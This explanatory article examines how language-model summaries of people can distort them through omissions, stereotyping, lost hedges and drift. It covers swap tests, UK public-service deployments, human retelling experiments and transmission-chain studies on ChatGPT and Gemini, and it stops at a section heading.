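# How language models distort people when they summarize them

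## What it means for a summary to distort a person

A large language model is a program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing, and one of its most common uses is summarizing documents. Hospitals, councils and government departments now use these models to summarize documents about people, such as care notes and interview transcripts, and an official who has to decide something about a person may well read the summary first. A summary distorts a person when it gives the reader a picture of them that the full document would not have given, which can happen even when every sentence in the summary is true.

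### One record, two summaries

Here is an invented record, of the sort a social worker might write:

> Margaret Doyle is 83 and lives alone in a second-floor flat. She fell twice in March and has used a walking frame since. She cannot get in or out of the bath on her own; her daughter helps her on Sundays. Her GP thinks she may have early Parkinson's disease and has referred her for tests. She cooks for herself and plays bridge on Thursdays. In April she turned down a care package because the visits clashed with her bridge game.

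A model might turn it into this. Call it the falls summary:

> Mrs Doyle, 83, lives alone in a second-floor flat. She fell twice in March and cannot get in or out of the bath on her own. In April she turned down a care package.

Or into this, the bridge summary:

> Mrs Doyle, 83, cooks for herself and plays bridge on Thursdays. She gets about with a walking frame, and her daughter helps her with her bath on Sundays.

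Every sentence in both summaries matches the record. But a care manager with one home visit left this week would probably give it to the woman in the falls summary rather than the woman in the bridge summary.

An omission is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. The bridge summary omits the falls. The falls summary includes the refused care package but omits the reason for the refusal, which makes a scheduling clash look like stubbornness. Both omit the suspected Parkinson's disease, arguably the most important item in the record. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source does not support, such as "Mrs Doyle has had a stroke." Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. Neither summary contains a hallucination, so both are completely faithful, and a program that scored only faithfulness would pass them.

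Bias is a difference in how a model treats groups, so two summaries of one woman are not enough to show it. Suppose a model tends to write about falls when it summarizes men's records and about bridge when it summarizes women's, even when the records differ only in gender. This is inclusion bias, in which the model selects different facts for different groups. In linguistic bias, the model includes the same facts but words them differently for different groups. For example, "Cannot get in or out of the bath on her own" and "her daughter helps her with her bath" describe the same difficulty, but only the first sounds like an unmet need.

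The term inclusion bias comes from Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, who meant something narrower by it: whether a person's apparent group affects that person's chance of a mention in the summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, widened it to the topics that a summary covers. Steen and Markert also put a number on their version. If *p*₁ is the share of people from one group in the source who make it into the summary, and *p*₂ the (smaller) share from another group, the score is

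$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)} - 1$$

If 60% of the men and 50% of the women are mentioned, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the score is 0.5. A score of zero means no inclusion bias.

### Why a summarizer has to choose

Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Story Gets Told?* that anyone who condenses a text, person or machine, decides what to include and how to word it. The Doyle record holds about twelve separate facts. Even before wording is considered, a summary with room for six has 924 possible selections, all of which could be faithful. The choice matters more as the source gets longer. In one of the life-story interviews that Subbiah and colleagues studied, a man described early academic success and then a slide into addiction connected to his family. A model's summary left out the early success and so falsely described his entire life as revolving around addiction.

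A language model makes these choices one small step at a time. Given the source document *d*, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. The probability of a whole summary *s* is the product of the steps:

$$p(s \mid d) = \prod_{t} p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, d)$$

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same record can yield a different summary on each run. Subbiah and colleagues therefore treat each summary as one sample from many possible summaries, and generate several.

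Both the record and the model's prior shape those probabilities. A prior is what a person or model expects before seeing the particular case, and a model's prior comes from its training. After "Mrs Doyle, 83," the record supports "lives alone" and "plays bridge" equally well. Writing about 83-year-old women in care probably contains the first phrase far more often, and that may be enough to make the model choose it. The record rules out most of the false continuations but does much less to rank the true ones, so the prior can strongly influence which true one the model writes.

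### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

Every summarizer makes mistakes. What matters for fairness is whether they point the same way. The signed error is the summary's value minus the source's value, with the plus or minus sign kept. Suppose three models summarize the records of four people, and each summary gives the person's weekly hours of care:

| Hours in the record | Scattered model | Low model | Middling model |
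|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 (+2) | 8 (−2) | 12 (+2) |
| 14 | 12 (−2) | 12 (−2) | 16 (+2) |
| 22 | 24 (+2) | 20 (−2) | 20 (−2) |
| 30 | 28 (−2) | 28 (−2) | 28 (−2) |
| Average signed error | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Each model is off by two hours every time, so a plain accuracy score cannot tell them apart. The scattered model's errors are random, and over many records they tend to cancel. The low model shows systematic distortion: error that leans the same way across many summaries. (Four records would not prove it. If the signs came from coin flips, four minuses in a row would turn up one time in sixteen.)

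The middling model also has an average error of zero, but it overstates care in everyone who has little and understates it in everyone who has a lot. To detect this, a researcher has to group the errors by how much care the source shows before averaging them.

The same method works for tone. Subbiah and colleagues, for instance, measure the share of words in an interview that belong to an emotional category and the share in its summaries. They subtract the interview's share from the summaries' share and divide the result by the average of the two. If such words made up 4% of the interview and 2% of its summaries, the score would be −0.67.

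Summaries can systematically distort people in four main directions. Stereotyping moves a person toward common beliefs about their group, as when a summary keeps Mrs Doyle's cooking and her daughter but omits her falls. Regression to the typical makes an unusual person look closer to the expected one, as when a woman who turns down carers for the sake of a card game is described as a typical frail 83-year-old. The two overlap because a stereotype is a prior about a group, but regression to the typical can happen to anyone who is unusual in any respect. Summaries can also move numbers up or down, as when two falls become "several". Finally, they can lose a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a statement as uncertain. In her record, Mrs Doyle "may have early Parkinson's disease", and omitting "may" turns this into a diagnosis that no doctor has made.

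### The swap test

Comparing summaries of real men with summaries of real women doesn't work well as a test for gender bias, because the source documents already differ. Steen and Markert counted gendered words in two standard collections of news articles and found that 62% were male in one and 74% in the other. Articles with more male words tended to be about sport, and those with more female words about family.

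To show the trouble this causes, they built some deliberately crude summarizers. One picked three sentences at random, so it could not add any bias. Another, designed to be sexist, picked the sentences with the most male words in sport articles and the most female words in family articles. One measure compares the summaries with an even split between male and female words, and a lower score is supposed to mean less bias. On the first collection, the random summarizer scored 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02. Correcting for the imbalance in the articles changed these scores to 0.02 and 0.10, but a third summarizer, which looked only at an article's topic, still scored worse than the sexist one, at 0.14.

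The swap test gets round this by changing the trait and holding everything else fixed:

1. Take a real document about a person.
2. Make a second version that differs only in the trait. For gender, that means changing first names, pronouns and titles, so Mrs Doyle becomes Mr Doyle.
3. Check that nothing else has changed. Rickman threw out pairs whose sentence counts or words per sentence did not match, apart from gendered words.
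4. Have the same model summarize both versions with the same settings, and do it repeatedly, since even an unbiased model varies from run to run.
5. Compare the facts, the wording and the tone of the two sets of summaries.
6. Repeat this over many documents and test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

A swap test can find almost no bias. Steen and Markert made 20 altered versions of each of 683 news documents and gave them to the summarization models BART and Pegasus and to three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model. No model scored above 0.04 on inclusion bias, which concerns who gets mentioned. The gender bias they found was mostly in the hallucinations. For example, a BART model described a Melissa Levin as her company's first female executive, which the article did not support. News stories are a fairly easy test, though. When Rickman swapped the gender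 in care records, one 2024 model treated men and women alike, but another did not.

The idea behind the test is counterfactual fairness, which Rickman takes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues. A model is fair to a person in this sense if its output is the same in the actual world as in an imagined one where only that person's gender, race or similar trait is different. As a formula:

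$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x) \quad \text{for all } y \text{ and } a'$$

Here *Ŷ* is the model's output, *A* is the trait, *a* is its actual value, *a′* is any other value, and *X* is everything else about the person. The arrow means setting the trait by hand. Both sides are probabilities, so two summaries may differ by chance as long as the distribution of possible outputs is the same. This is easy to check for an insurance premium, but when the output is a summary, *y* is an entire text. Nobody can work out the probability of every text, so researchers compare topics, word counts and tone instead.

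The formula doesn't measure whether a summary is true, so a model that left the falls out of every record, Mr Doyle's and Mrs Doyle's alike, would pass perfectly. Steen and Markert ask only that a summarizer be faithful and not amplify the source's bias. They reject requiring equal space for every group, because a model could meet that standard only by counteracting what the source contains. That seems right for a summarizer, but it means a faithful summary of a prejudiced record will repeat the prejudice and can still pass.

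The swap test doesn't work for some records. Rickman removed those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, such as a history of mastectomy, because changing the pronouns would not produce a comparable situation. In some cases gender is relevant and the summaries ought to differ. Skewed summaries may do the most harm in the records that were removed.

### Where public services use these summaries

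The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a model to summarize asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials in a 2024 pilot reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster with a summary. Specialists read every summary beforehand and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool, but the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups of claimants.

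The tool went into regular use in April 2026. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The minister responsible told Parliament that officials must still read all the evidence before they decide (Norris, 2026, in *Asylum*). But *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that claimants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews.

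Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first review, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed. The pass mark may have been different in the pilot, so the rise from the pilot's 9% does not necessarily show that the summaries got worse. Checkers score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that a bad score there cannot fail it. A summary fails if it is factually inconsistent or useless for getting oriented in the case. The falls summary and the bridge summary would both have a good chance of passing.

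Social workers use similar tools to transcribe their conversations with families, and some also have the tool write the summary. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities used one such product in 2025. The article draws on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The institute interviewed a small sample of 39 social workers in 17 councils (Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). Most liked the tools, but some had caught serious errors, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker suspects that social workers would find a slight, persistent gender bias harder to spot than a plain mistake. This is surely correct, since a social worker reading Mrs Doyle's summary never sees what the tool would have written about Mr Doyle.

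The Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people legally barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches a model's summary to every referral it receives. It receives 1,200 referrals a month and has published no accuracy figure for the summaries, according to Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.

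## How people distort people when they retell stories

For about a century, psychologists have studied how people summarize one another, mainly by using transmission chains, also called serial reproduction. One person reads or hears a story and retells it from memory. A second person gets only that retelling and retells it in turn, and so on. A bias too slight to notice in one retelling can add up over five or ten, so chains are a good way to find out what retellers expect other people to be like.

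### An owl becomes a cat

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the method famous with his 1932 book *Remembering*. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering*, he explains that he wanted to study the combined effect of changes made by many people, as when a rumor or a decorative design spreads through a group.

Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts," a Native American folk tale. A young man joins a war party, learns that the other warriors are ghosts, and dies the next morning with a contorted face as something black comes out of his mouth. Bartlett's English-speaking participants each read a version and wrote it out from memory. According to Save My Exams' *Key Study*, a revision guide for students, they left out the contorted face and the black thing, and soon the ghosts too. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and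 Griffiths, 2010) notes that retellers replaced other supernatural details with ones familiar in English culture. In another chain, participants drew an Egyptian hieroglyph that looks like an owl, and after repeated copying from memory it turned into a cat.

Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, dispute the common textbook claim that these chains prove memory is always unreliable. They point out that Bartlett chose folk stories partly because he expected them to change a lot, and that one of his participants could still recall two proper names from "The War of the Ghosts" about ten years later. On their reading of his theory, people remember new material using schemas, which are organized background knowledge about how things usually go. People reshape material that clashes with their schemas but can be made to fit, and they keep the rest much as it was. If that is right, a chain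 should most distort whatever is unusual about a person.

Material also loses more accuracy when people pass it on than when one person recalls it repeatedly. In *Bartlett revisited*, an experiment with word lists, accuracy stayed constant when the same person recalled a list several times but fell markedly when people passed the list from one to another. Each later person in a chain starts from a version that already contains errors and has no way to check it.

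### Leveling, sharpening and assimilation

Rumors during the Second World War led the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman to run experiments in which people passed on a description by word of mouth. They published the work in 1945 and again in a 1947 book. Allport and Postman (1960), a reprint of the 1945 paper in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, describes the procedure. Someone described a picture, giving about twenty details, to a volunteer who could not see it. The volunteer told a second person, who told a third, and so on through six or seven people, all instructed to be as accurate as possible. Over forty groups took part, from schoolchildren to police officers.

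Allport and Postman used three terms for what happened. Leveling is the loss of detail. In 11 of the experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, with the steepest loss at the start. After that the accounts changed little, because a short statement is easy to repeat.

In sharpening, the counterpart of leveling, the few details that remain stand out more, and some are exaggerated. One large Black man in a picture became "four" or "several" in the retellings. In model summaries, numbers may shrink instead. Sometimes a word was kept because it was odd. In one chain, "remonstrating" survived from the first report to the last.

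In assimilation, a listener's habits, interests and expectations determine which details the listener drops and how the others change. In retellings, people moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner, where Americans expect one to be, and soon had a Red Cross truck carrying medical supplies instead of explosives. In the terms used for summaries, leveling produces omissions, while assimilation can produce hallucinations that sound more plausible than the truth.

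The most famous example of assimilation involves a picture of a white man holding a razor while he argues with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the razor was in the Black man's hand by the final report. Allport and Postman did not conclude that the retellers were hostile, since someone who merely knows the stereotype could make the same mistake. This matters for language models because they learn from text full of the same stereotypes. Black participants changed the stories differently, almost always avoiding any mention of skin color. One of them, who heard that a man in a zoot suit was Black, said only that he was "possibly" Black.

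*Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (Treadway and McCloskey, 1989) found that later writers on eyewitnesses had repeatedly and wrongly cited the razor study as proof that stereotypes make witnesses misperceive or misremember events. But nobody in the chain had seen the picture. The razor changed hands as people heard and retold the story, so the study is more relevant to summaries than to eyewitnesses.

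Allport and Postman thought real rumors would change even more than their laboratory ones, because ordinary gossips aren't trying to be accurate. But *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (Schachter and Burdick, 1955) found no distortion in a rumor planted outside the laboratory. This may be because rumors are often only a sentence long, and because people in ordinary life can ask questions or hear the same thing from someone else. Laboratory chains remove both protections, so their results are probably a poor guide to what happens when readers can check.

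### Stereotypes lose early and win late

The razor result seems to conflict with research on individual memory. People tested alone often remember information that contradicts a stereotype better than information that fits it, perhaps because surprising details stand out. Why, then, would a story passed along a chain of people end in a stereotype?

Kashima (2000), in *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, passed a story about a man and a woman through chains of five people. Some of what the characters did fitted gender stereotypes, and some went against them. Under some circumstances, people near the start of a chain reproduced more of the inconsistent details than the consistent ones. But toward the end, the consistent details had survived better, regardless of which kind people had reproduced more at the start.

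This reversal can happen only if retention rates change as a story is passed along. If every reteller kept 80% of the surviving inconsistent details and 70% of the surviving consistent ones, the inconsistent details would always stay ahead. Kashima attributed the reversal to a tendency for groups to retain information that their members share.

An example with invented numbers shows how details that fit a stereotype could come to outnumber those that don't, even if no reteller prefers the stereotype. Suppose a story has ten details of each kind. Each reteller passes on eight in ten of the inconsistent details they hear, but which ones they pass on varies because people are struck by different things. Every reteller keeps the same seven consistent details because they all know the same stereotype. After one retelling, the story has eight inconsistent details and seven consistent ones. The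 seven consistent details remain in later retellings, but the inconsistent ones fall to 6.4 on average after two retellings and 3.3 after five.

Lyons and Kashima (2001), in *The reproduction of culture*, also found that a story about a football player whose behavior partly fitted the stereotype of football players became more stereotypical as people passed it on. *Transmitting stereotype-relevant information in conversation* reports two experiments with Chinese undergraduates, each with ten chains of four people who spoke face to face. One used another football story, and the other used a research report about men of the Tchambuli, a people of Papua New Guinea. In both, the students passed on more details that fitted the stereotype than details that contradicted it.

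People also favor their own group when they retell a story about it. Kashima and Kostopoulos (2004), in *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping*, had chains of five people retell a story with positive and negative details about their own group, and the negative details quickly dropped out.

### Memory or the wish to be understood?

There are two main explanations for the drift toward stereotypes. People may forget details that don't fit, or they may remember them but leave them out because a story that matches what the listener already believes is easier to tell and to follow. The difference is important here because a language model could leave out such details without having forgotten them.

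Lyons and Kashima argue that the distortion comes from communication. Their best evidence is *The maintenance of cultural stereotypes in the conversational retelling of narratives* (Kashima, Lyons and Clark, 2013), in which people retold two stories in conversation. Details inconsistent with the stereotype sometimes attracted more attention during the conversation, but this did not make people more likely to pass them on. People presumably noticed the details they discussed, so simple forgetting is not a very convincing explanation for leaving them out of the next retelling, although it isn't ruled out.

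In *Many mickles make a muckle*, Dallimore and colleagues passed lists of men's and women's personality attributes along chains of people. The lists had no plot to keep coherent. The attributes were balanced between the genders at the start, but after only four people they had become full of traditional stereotypes. The effect was weaker when the material included only one gender. Dallimore and colleagues attribute the stereotyping to a memory bias that participants shared.

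Memory and the choice of what to say probably both distort retellings. Memory alone may explain the distortion in bare lists, but when people retell stories, especially to a listener, their choice of what to say seems to cause much of it. Bartlett noted that people who write out a story alone are under hardly any social pressure, so his experiments could show little about its effects.

### What survives when the facts do not

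The emotional tone of a story survives retelling much better than its details. In *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke report on 19,086 retellings by 12,840 participants, the largest experiment of this kind up to then. Stories stayed about as happy or sad as they had been, but their causes and effects became less coherent. Bartlett had suggested that retellers turn a story into a chain of causes and effects that makes sense to them. Breithaupt and colleagues suggest instead that retellers reduce a story to a judgment of how things turned out, and then select, reorder or invent events to fit that judgment.

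Embarrassment also survived well, but disgust and risk did not. The result for risk is worrying because the chance of another fall is much of what a care manager needs to learn from Mrs Doyle's record, and retellers seem to lose this sort of information.

*Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, another experiment, by Breithaupt and colleagues with 2,389 participants, found that people preserved how surprising a story was even when they dropped or changed the event that caused the surprise. A retelling can therefore match the tone of its source and still get a person's life wrong. Comparing the share of emotional words in a source and its summary, as Subbiah and colleagues do with life stories, would not catch such errors.

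### The mathematics of drift

Xu and Griffiths worked out what a chain should do if every reteller reasons well from imperfect information. Suppose the story gives someone's age. The reteller has a prior about ages in stories like this one: a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *s*₀. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The reteller's grasp of the number is also noisy, and the variance of the noise is *s*ₓ. If the reteller takes in the value *x*, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true age *μ* by multiplying the prior by the chance of taking in *x* when the truth is *μ*:

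$$p(\mu \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2s_0}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2s_x}\right)$$

The product is another bell curve. At its peak the two pulls balance, so that (*m* − *μ*)/*s*₀ + (*x* − *μ*)/*s*ₓ = 0. Solving for *μ* gives the expected retelling:

$$Lx + (1-L)m, \qquad L = \frac{s_0}{s_0+s_x}$$

*L* is the weight the reteller gives to the source. When the source is very clear, *s*ₓ is small and *L* is close to 1. When the reteller's expectation is very firm, *s*₀ is small and *L* is close to 0.

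The next person does the same thing to the new value. Subtracting *m* from both sides shows that each retelling multiplies the expected distance from *m* by *L*. After *n* retellings of an original value *x*₀, the expected value is

$$m + L^n(x_0 - m)$$

Suppose the person in the story is 95, retellers expect people in such stories to be about 80, and *L* is 0.75. The table also shows the same chain for a 65-year-old.

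| Retellings | Truly 95 | Truly 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 65 |
| 1 | 91.3 | 68.8 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 76.4 |
| 10 | 80.8 | 79.2 |

The 95-year-old's stated age falls to about 91 after one retelling and about 84 after five. The two signed errors add up to zero in every row, as they did for the middling model in the care-hours example. This pattern is regression to the typical. Texts drift toward a form called the attractor when people retell them repeatedly, and here the attractor is an age of 80.

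Each reteller is acting sensibly, but a reteller or machine tuned to be right on average can be reliably wrong about unusual people. With a noise variance of 25 (a typical slip of five years) and a prior variance of 75, *L* is again 0.75. Repeating the noisy number unchanged has an expected squared error of 25. Blending it with the prior cuts this to 18.75, averaged over everyone the reteller might hear about. The error falls to about 14 for an 80-year-old but rises to about 28 for the 95-year-old.

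A more general result, which Xu and Griffiths take from earlier work on learning, does not need bell curves. Suppose each reteller picks a possible truth at random, in proportion to *p*(*μ* | *x*), and passes on a noisy version of it. Under mild conditions, the versions at the end of a long chain follow the distribution

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid \mu)\,p(\mu)\,d\mu$$

The original story does not appear in this formula. If we draw a truth from the prior and then a noisy version of that truth, we can redraw the truth to fit the version, and then the version to fit the new truth, without changing the overall distribution of such pairs. Each retelling does this, so a chain that reaches the distribution in the formula stays there. After enough retellings, we can learn from the output what the retellers already believed, but nothing about the person in the original story.

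### Testing the model on fish

Xu and Griffiths tested the model with drawings of fish that differed only in width. They trained two groups of students to recognize fish from a farm. The farm fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it. Each student's answers became the fish shown to the next student, through 18 students per group.

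Both chains began with the same spread of widths. The first students' answers averaged 4.22 and 4.21 cm, and the last students' averaged 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The group that had trained on wider fish ended with wider fish, as the model predicts. The size of the individual errors implies an *L* of about 0.66, so each student moved a fish's width about a third of the way toward the attractor.

But both groups ended well below the widths in their training. In another experiment without training, the fish settled at a width of about 3.54 cm, and Xu and Griffiths suggest that the trained students had blended this everyday expectation with what they had just learned. That explanation fits the second group but not the first, whose final width of 3.20 cm was below both the expected 3.54 cm and the 3.66 cm from its training. Something besides the students' expectations was probably reducing the widths.

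The last experiment is the closest to stereotyping. Students learned that red and blue fish had different typical widths, and then reproduced fish whose color they could see. For 34 of 35 students, the results formed two clusters, whose means averaged 3.10 and 3.91 cm. The students shifted each fish's width toward the one typical of its color. When the fish were gray, only 18 of 34 students clearly produced two clusters.

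Xu and Griffiths's experiments with fish widths show that drift toward the expected can happen without any prejudice or carelessness. They did not measure how strong this drift is for descriptions of people, and they say that other kinds of material still need testing.

### What a language model does differently

The most obvious objection to applying this to language models is that a model doesn't have to remember the source, because the whole record is in front of it while it writes. In the equations, *s*ₓ is close to 0 and *L* is close to 1. A model that reads "95" can copy it, in which case the formula predicts no drift, even after a hundred retellings.

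This objection is strong for single facts such as ages, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too much. The first is that fading memory may not be the main cause of the human bias either. *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations* (Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues, 2021) reports 85 online experiments in which 9,202 people had to remember where a dot had been on a picture. Along the chains, the dots drifted toward landmarks such as the corners of a triangle. Changing how long people had to remember the position made little difference to this pattern, while giving them less time to look changed it much more. The paper concludes that the bias arises while people are taking in the picture. Remembering a dot's position is different from retelling someone's life, but a reader who has the source available may still take it in unevenly.

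The second reason is that the equations describe how a reteller reports one value, but not how the reteller chooses which facts to report. A model's prior can influence that choice even in a faithful summary. The conversational chains suggest that people also leave out details they have clearly noticed.

Kashima's chains also involved several retellings, while most summaries involve only one. In those chains, only the early retellers sometimes favored the details that broke the stereotype. A model's first summary could do the same, or it could favor the stereotype from the start, so it is worth giving language models the same stories to see which details they keep.

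## The same retelling experiments run on language models

To run a transmission chain on a language model, a researcher asks it to summarize a story, then to summarize its own summary, and so on. The model has access to the whole text it is summarizing at every step, so forgetting cannot explain what it leaves out. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, did this with material that psychologists had already tested on people. They used the version of ChatGPT from 9 January 2023, which is now almost four years old.

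### ChatGPT retells stories from human experiments

Acerbi and Stubbersfield took material from five published experiments in which people favored a certain kind of content when they passed a story on. They asked ChatGPT to summarize the story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary. They ran five chains of three steps for each experiment, with a slightly different set-up for the one on consumer products, and checked which pieces of the original information remained at each step. A third person who did not know the predictions repeated this check for four of the five experiments.

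The first story was Kashima's, about a married couple. It has stereotypical details, such as the wife cooking for a dinner party to which the husband has invited his boss in the hope of a promotion, and details that go against the stereotype, such as her going out for drinks with friends beforehand. The second story was about a girl flying to Australia who sits near a man with a nasty cold but also gets moved to business class. The third mixed social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, with nonsocial information, such as the weather. The fourth experiment used statements about products, including a running shoe whose strap could cause sprained ankles. The fifth used two invented creation myths.

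For each experiment, Acerbi and Stubbersfield fitted a model of this form:

$$\text{share kept} = \alpha + \beta c + u_{\text{step}} + v_{\text{chain}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *c* is 1 for the kind of content that people favor and 0 for the other kind, *u* and *v* allow for differences between steps and between chains, and *ε* is random error. *β* is the share of the favored kind that survived minus the share of the other kind that survived, so a *β* of 0.058 means a gap of 5.8 percentage points.

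| Content that ChatGPT kept more of | Compared with | *β* |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Goes against them | 0.058 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 0.117 |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 0.321 |
| Threats from a product | Other statements about it | 0.523 |
| Negative but harmless facts about a product | Neutral facts about it | 0.070 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange content in myths | Other content in the myths | 0.076 |

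All six differences were statistically significant and went in the same direction as in people. The stereotype effect was the smallest, and the threat effect was nine times as large. If the threat result carries over from running shoes to people, a model would probably keep Mrs Doyle's falls and omit her bridge.

The story about the flight also contained ambiguous acts. In one, the girl sees a man take an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly turned such acts into bad ones (*β* = 0.183), as people had in the original experiment. This is more serious than an omission because the summary contains an accusation that the source does not support. Care records contain many similar sentences. "Her grandson took her bank card to the shop" could describe an errand or a theft, and a summary that includes only one of these readings adds a claim about the grandson that is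 not in the record.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the story changed little in ChatGPT's later summaries. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that a single summary is therefore enough to produce these biases. This makes the result much more relevant to ordinary use, in which a model summarizes a document once and somebody reads it.

The stereotype advantage also appeared in the models' first retelling. Kashima's human retellers had sometimes favored details that broke the stereotype, but only early in the chain.

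Acerbi and Stubbersfield explain this by arguing that a language model's bias can only come from its training material, which probably contains more content that fits stereotypes than content that contradicts them. Ruling out other sources seems too strong, because developers also fine-tune their models. This further training teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people want, and it can change what the model does to a text. The instruction given to the model also matters.

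In the original experiment on social information, people remembered gossip about intense relationships no better than ordinary social facts. ChatGPT, however, kept significantly more of the gossip, and this accounted for most of the large social effect. The gossip in the story was mostly negative, so ChatGPT may have kept more of it because of its emotional tone rather than because it was about relationships.

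### How much five stories can show

The main weakness of this evidence is that the stereotype coefficient comes from only one story and one prompt. Early trials had shown that ChatGPT's summaries of the same story varied little, so the five chains were nearly five copies of one observation, and the second and third steps mostly repeated the first. The significance test shows that ChatGPT would probably do the same thing again with Kashima's story, but it cannot show what ChatGPT would do with other stories.

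A single story also makes it hard to tell whether a detail survived because it fits a stereotype or because the plot needs it. The dinner party for the boss is central to the plot, whereas the drinks with friends are easy to cut. Acerbi and Stubbersfield coded plot and background details separately, but the coefficient of 0.058 pools them. Swapping the roles would help separate the two explanations. If the husband cooked and the wife invited her boss, a model that selects details only for the plot would keep the cooking, while one that favors stereotypes would be more likely to drop it.

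Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not test other wordings of the prompt. They thought their prompt was unlikely to have produced the biases by itself, which is reasonable because it mentions neither gender nor danger. But without testing, we can't know how much a slightly different request would have changed the summaries.

They also expected later models to share most of these biases, because developers would see little harm in a preference for gossip or bad news and so no reason to train it away. Gender stereotypes are the exception, as developers do try to reduce them. The stereotype result, which matters most for fairness, is therefore the most likely to be out of date. None of the chain experiments below repeats the stereotype test on a newer model, since they used other texts and measured other things.

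### A news article after a hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran the most detailed of these later experiments, reported in *Lost Before Translation*, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They told the model that it had received some information from an AI agent and should share the important parts with the next one. Each relay was a fresh request with no memory of the earlier ones. They ran 100 chains of 100 relays for each text.

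The first text was an invented 195-word news article about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in it and checked which remained after each relay. On average, 8.8 details (34%) remained in the final text, which was about 50 words long.

Almost all of the loss came in the first 20 relays. Only about nine details were left by then, and the number hardly changed over the next 80. If every relay had dropped the same share of the remaining details, about 1.1%, the total would still have fallen to 34% after 100 relays, but 21 details would have been left after 20. The pattern resembles the leveling that Allport and Postman found.

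The kinds of detail differed greatly in how well they survived. The half-life in this table is the number of relays after which half of the details of that kind were gone:

| Share surviving 100 relays | Kinds of detail | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Half or more | The city's name (100%), the City Council (50%), the sum of money, quantities such as floor area | Over 100 relays |
| A quarter to a half | Dates (35%), the 6–3 vote (30%), the names of three people | 7 to 57 relays |
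| Under a quarter | Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges, the length of the project | 1 to 3 relays |

A reader at the end of the chain would know where the libraries were and what they would cost, but might well not know who objected to the plan or why. The short half-lives are the most worrying result for summaries of people. Hedges had a half-life of one relay, so about half of them disappeared the first time Gemini passed the article on.

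But the article had only one sum of money, one place and two hedges. The sum was in the first sentence and was the point of the story, while the percentages were poll results and the overspend on an old parks project. Gemini may have kept the important figure and dropped the minor ones, regardless of which were money and which were percentages. An article whose main figure was a percentage would have been a good check.

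Retellings of other texts in the same study lost much of the disagreement in the originals. One text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data and attributed each to people who hold it. By the end of the chains, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. All the original texts mentioned that every approach involved trade-offs, but only 59% of the final ones did. Language about frameworks and principles replaced phrases such as "one perspective". A care file often contains several people's views too. A daughter may think her mother should move, while the doctor is unsure and the mother wants to stay where she is. A summary that turned these into "factors affecting housing" would not show that one of the views belongs to the person whose life it concerns.

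How much of an argument survives also depends on what else is in the text. Ghafouri and Ferrara had language models relay arguments about two political questions, first separately and then four at a time. An argument about a university's reputation kept 38% of its content when relayed alone but 15% when relayed with three others. An argument about free speech kept more of its content when relayed with others, 27% compared with 18% alone. When the arguments appeared together, the ones that people generally find strong kept 25% of their content and the weak ones kept 14%.

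Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition mainly hurts weak arguments. But with only eight arguments, the difference between the losses of the strong and weak ones was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). Even so, a model that keeps Mrs Doyle's bridge game when summarizing a short, uneventful record might drop it when the record also includes two falls and a suspected illness, so results from short records may not hold for long ones.

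### Ten texts end up equally confident

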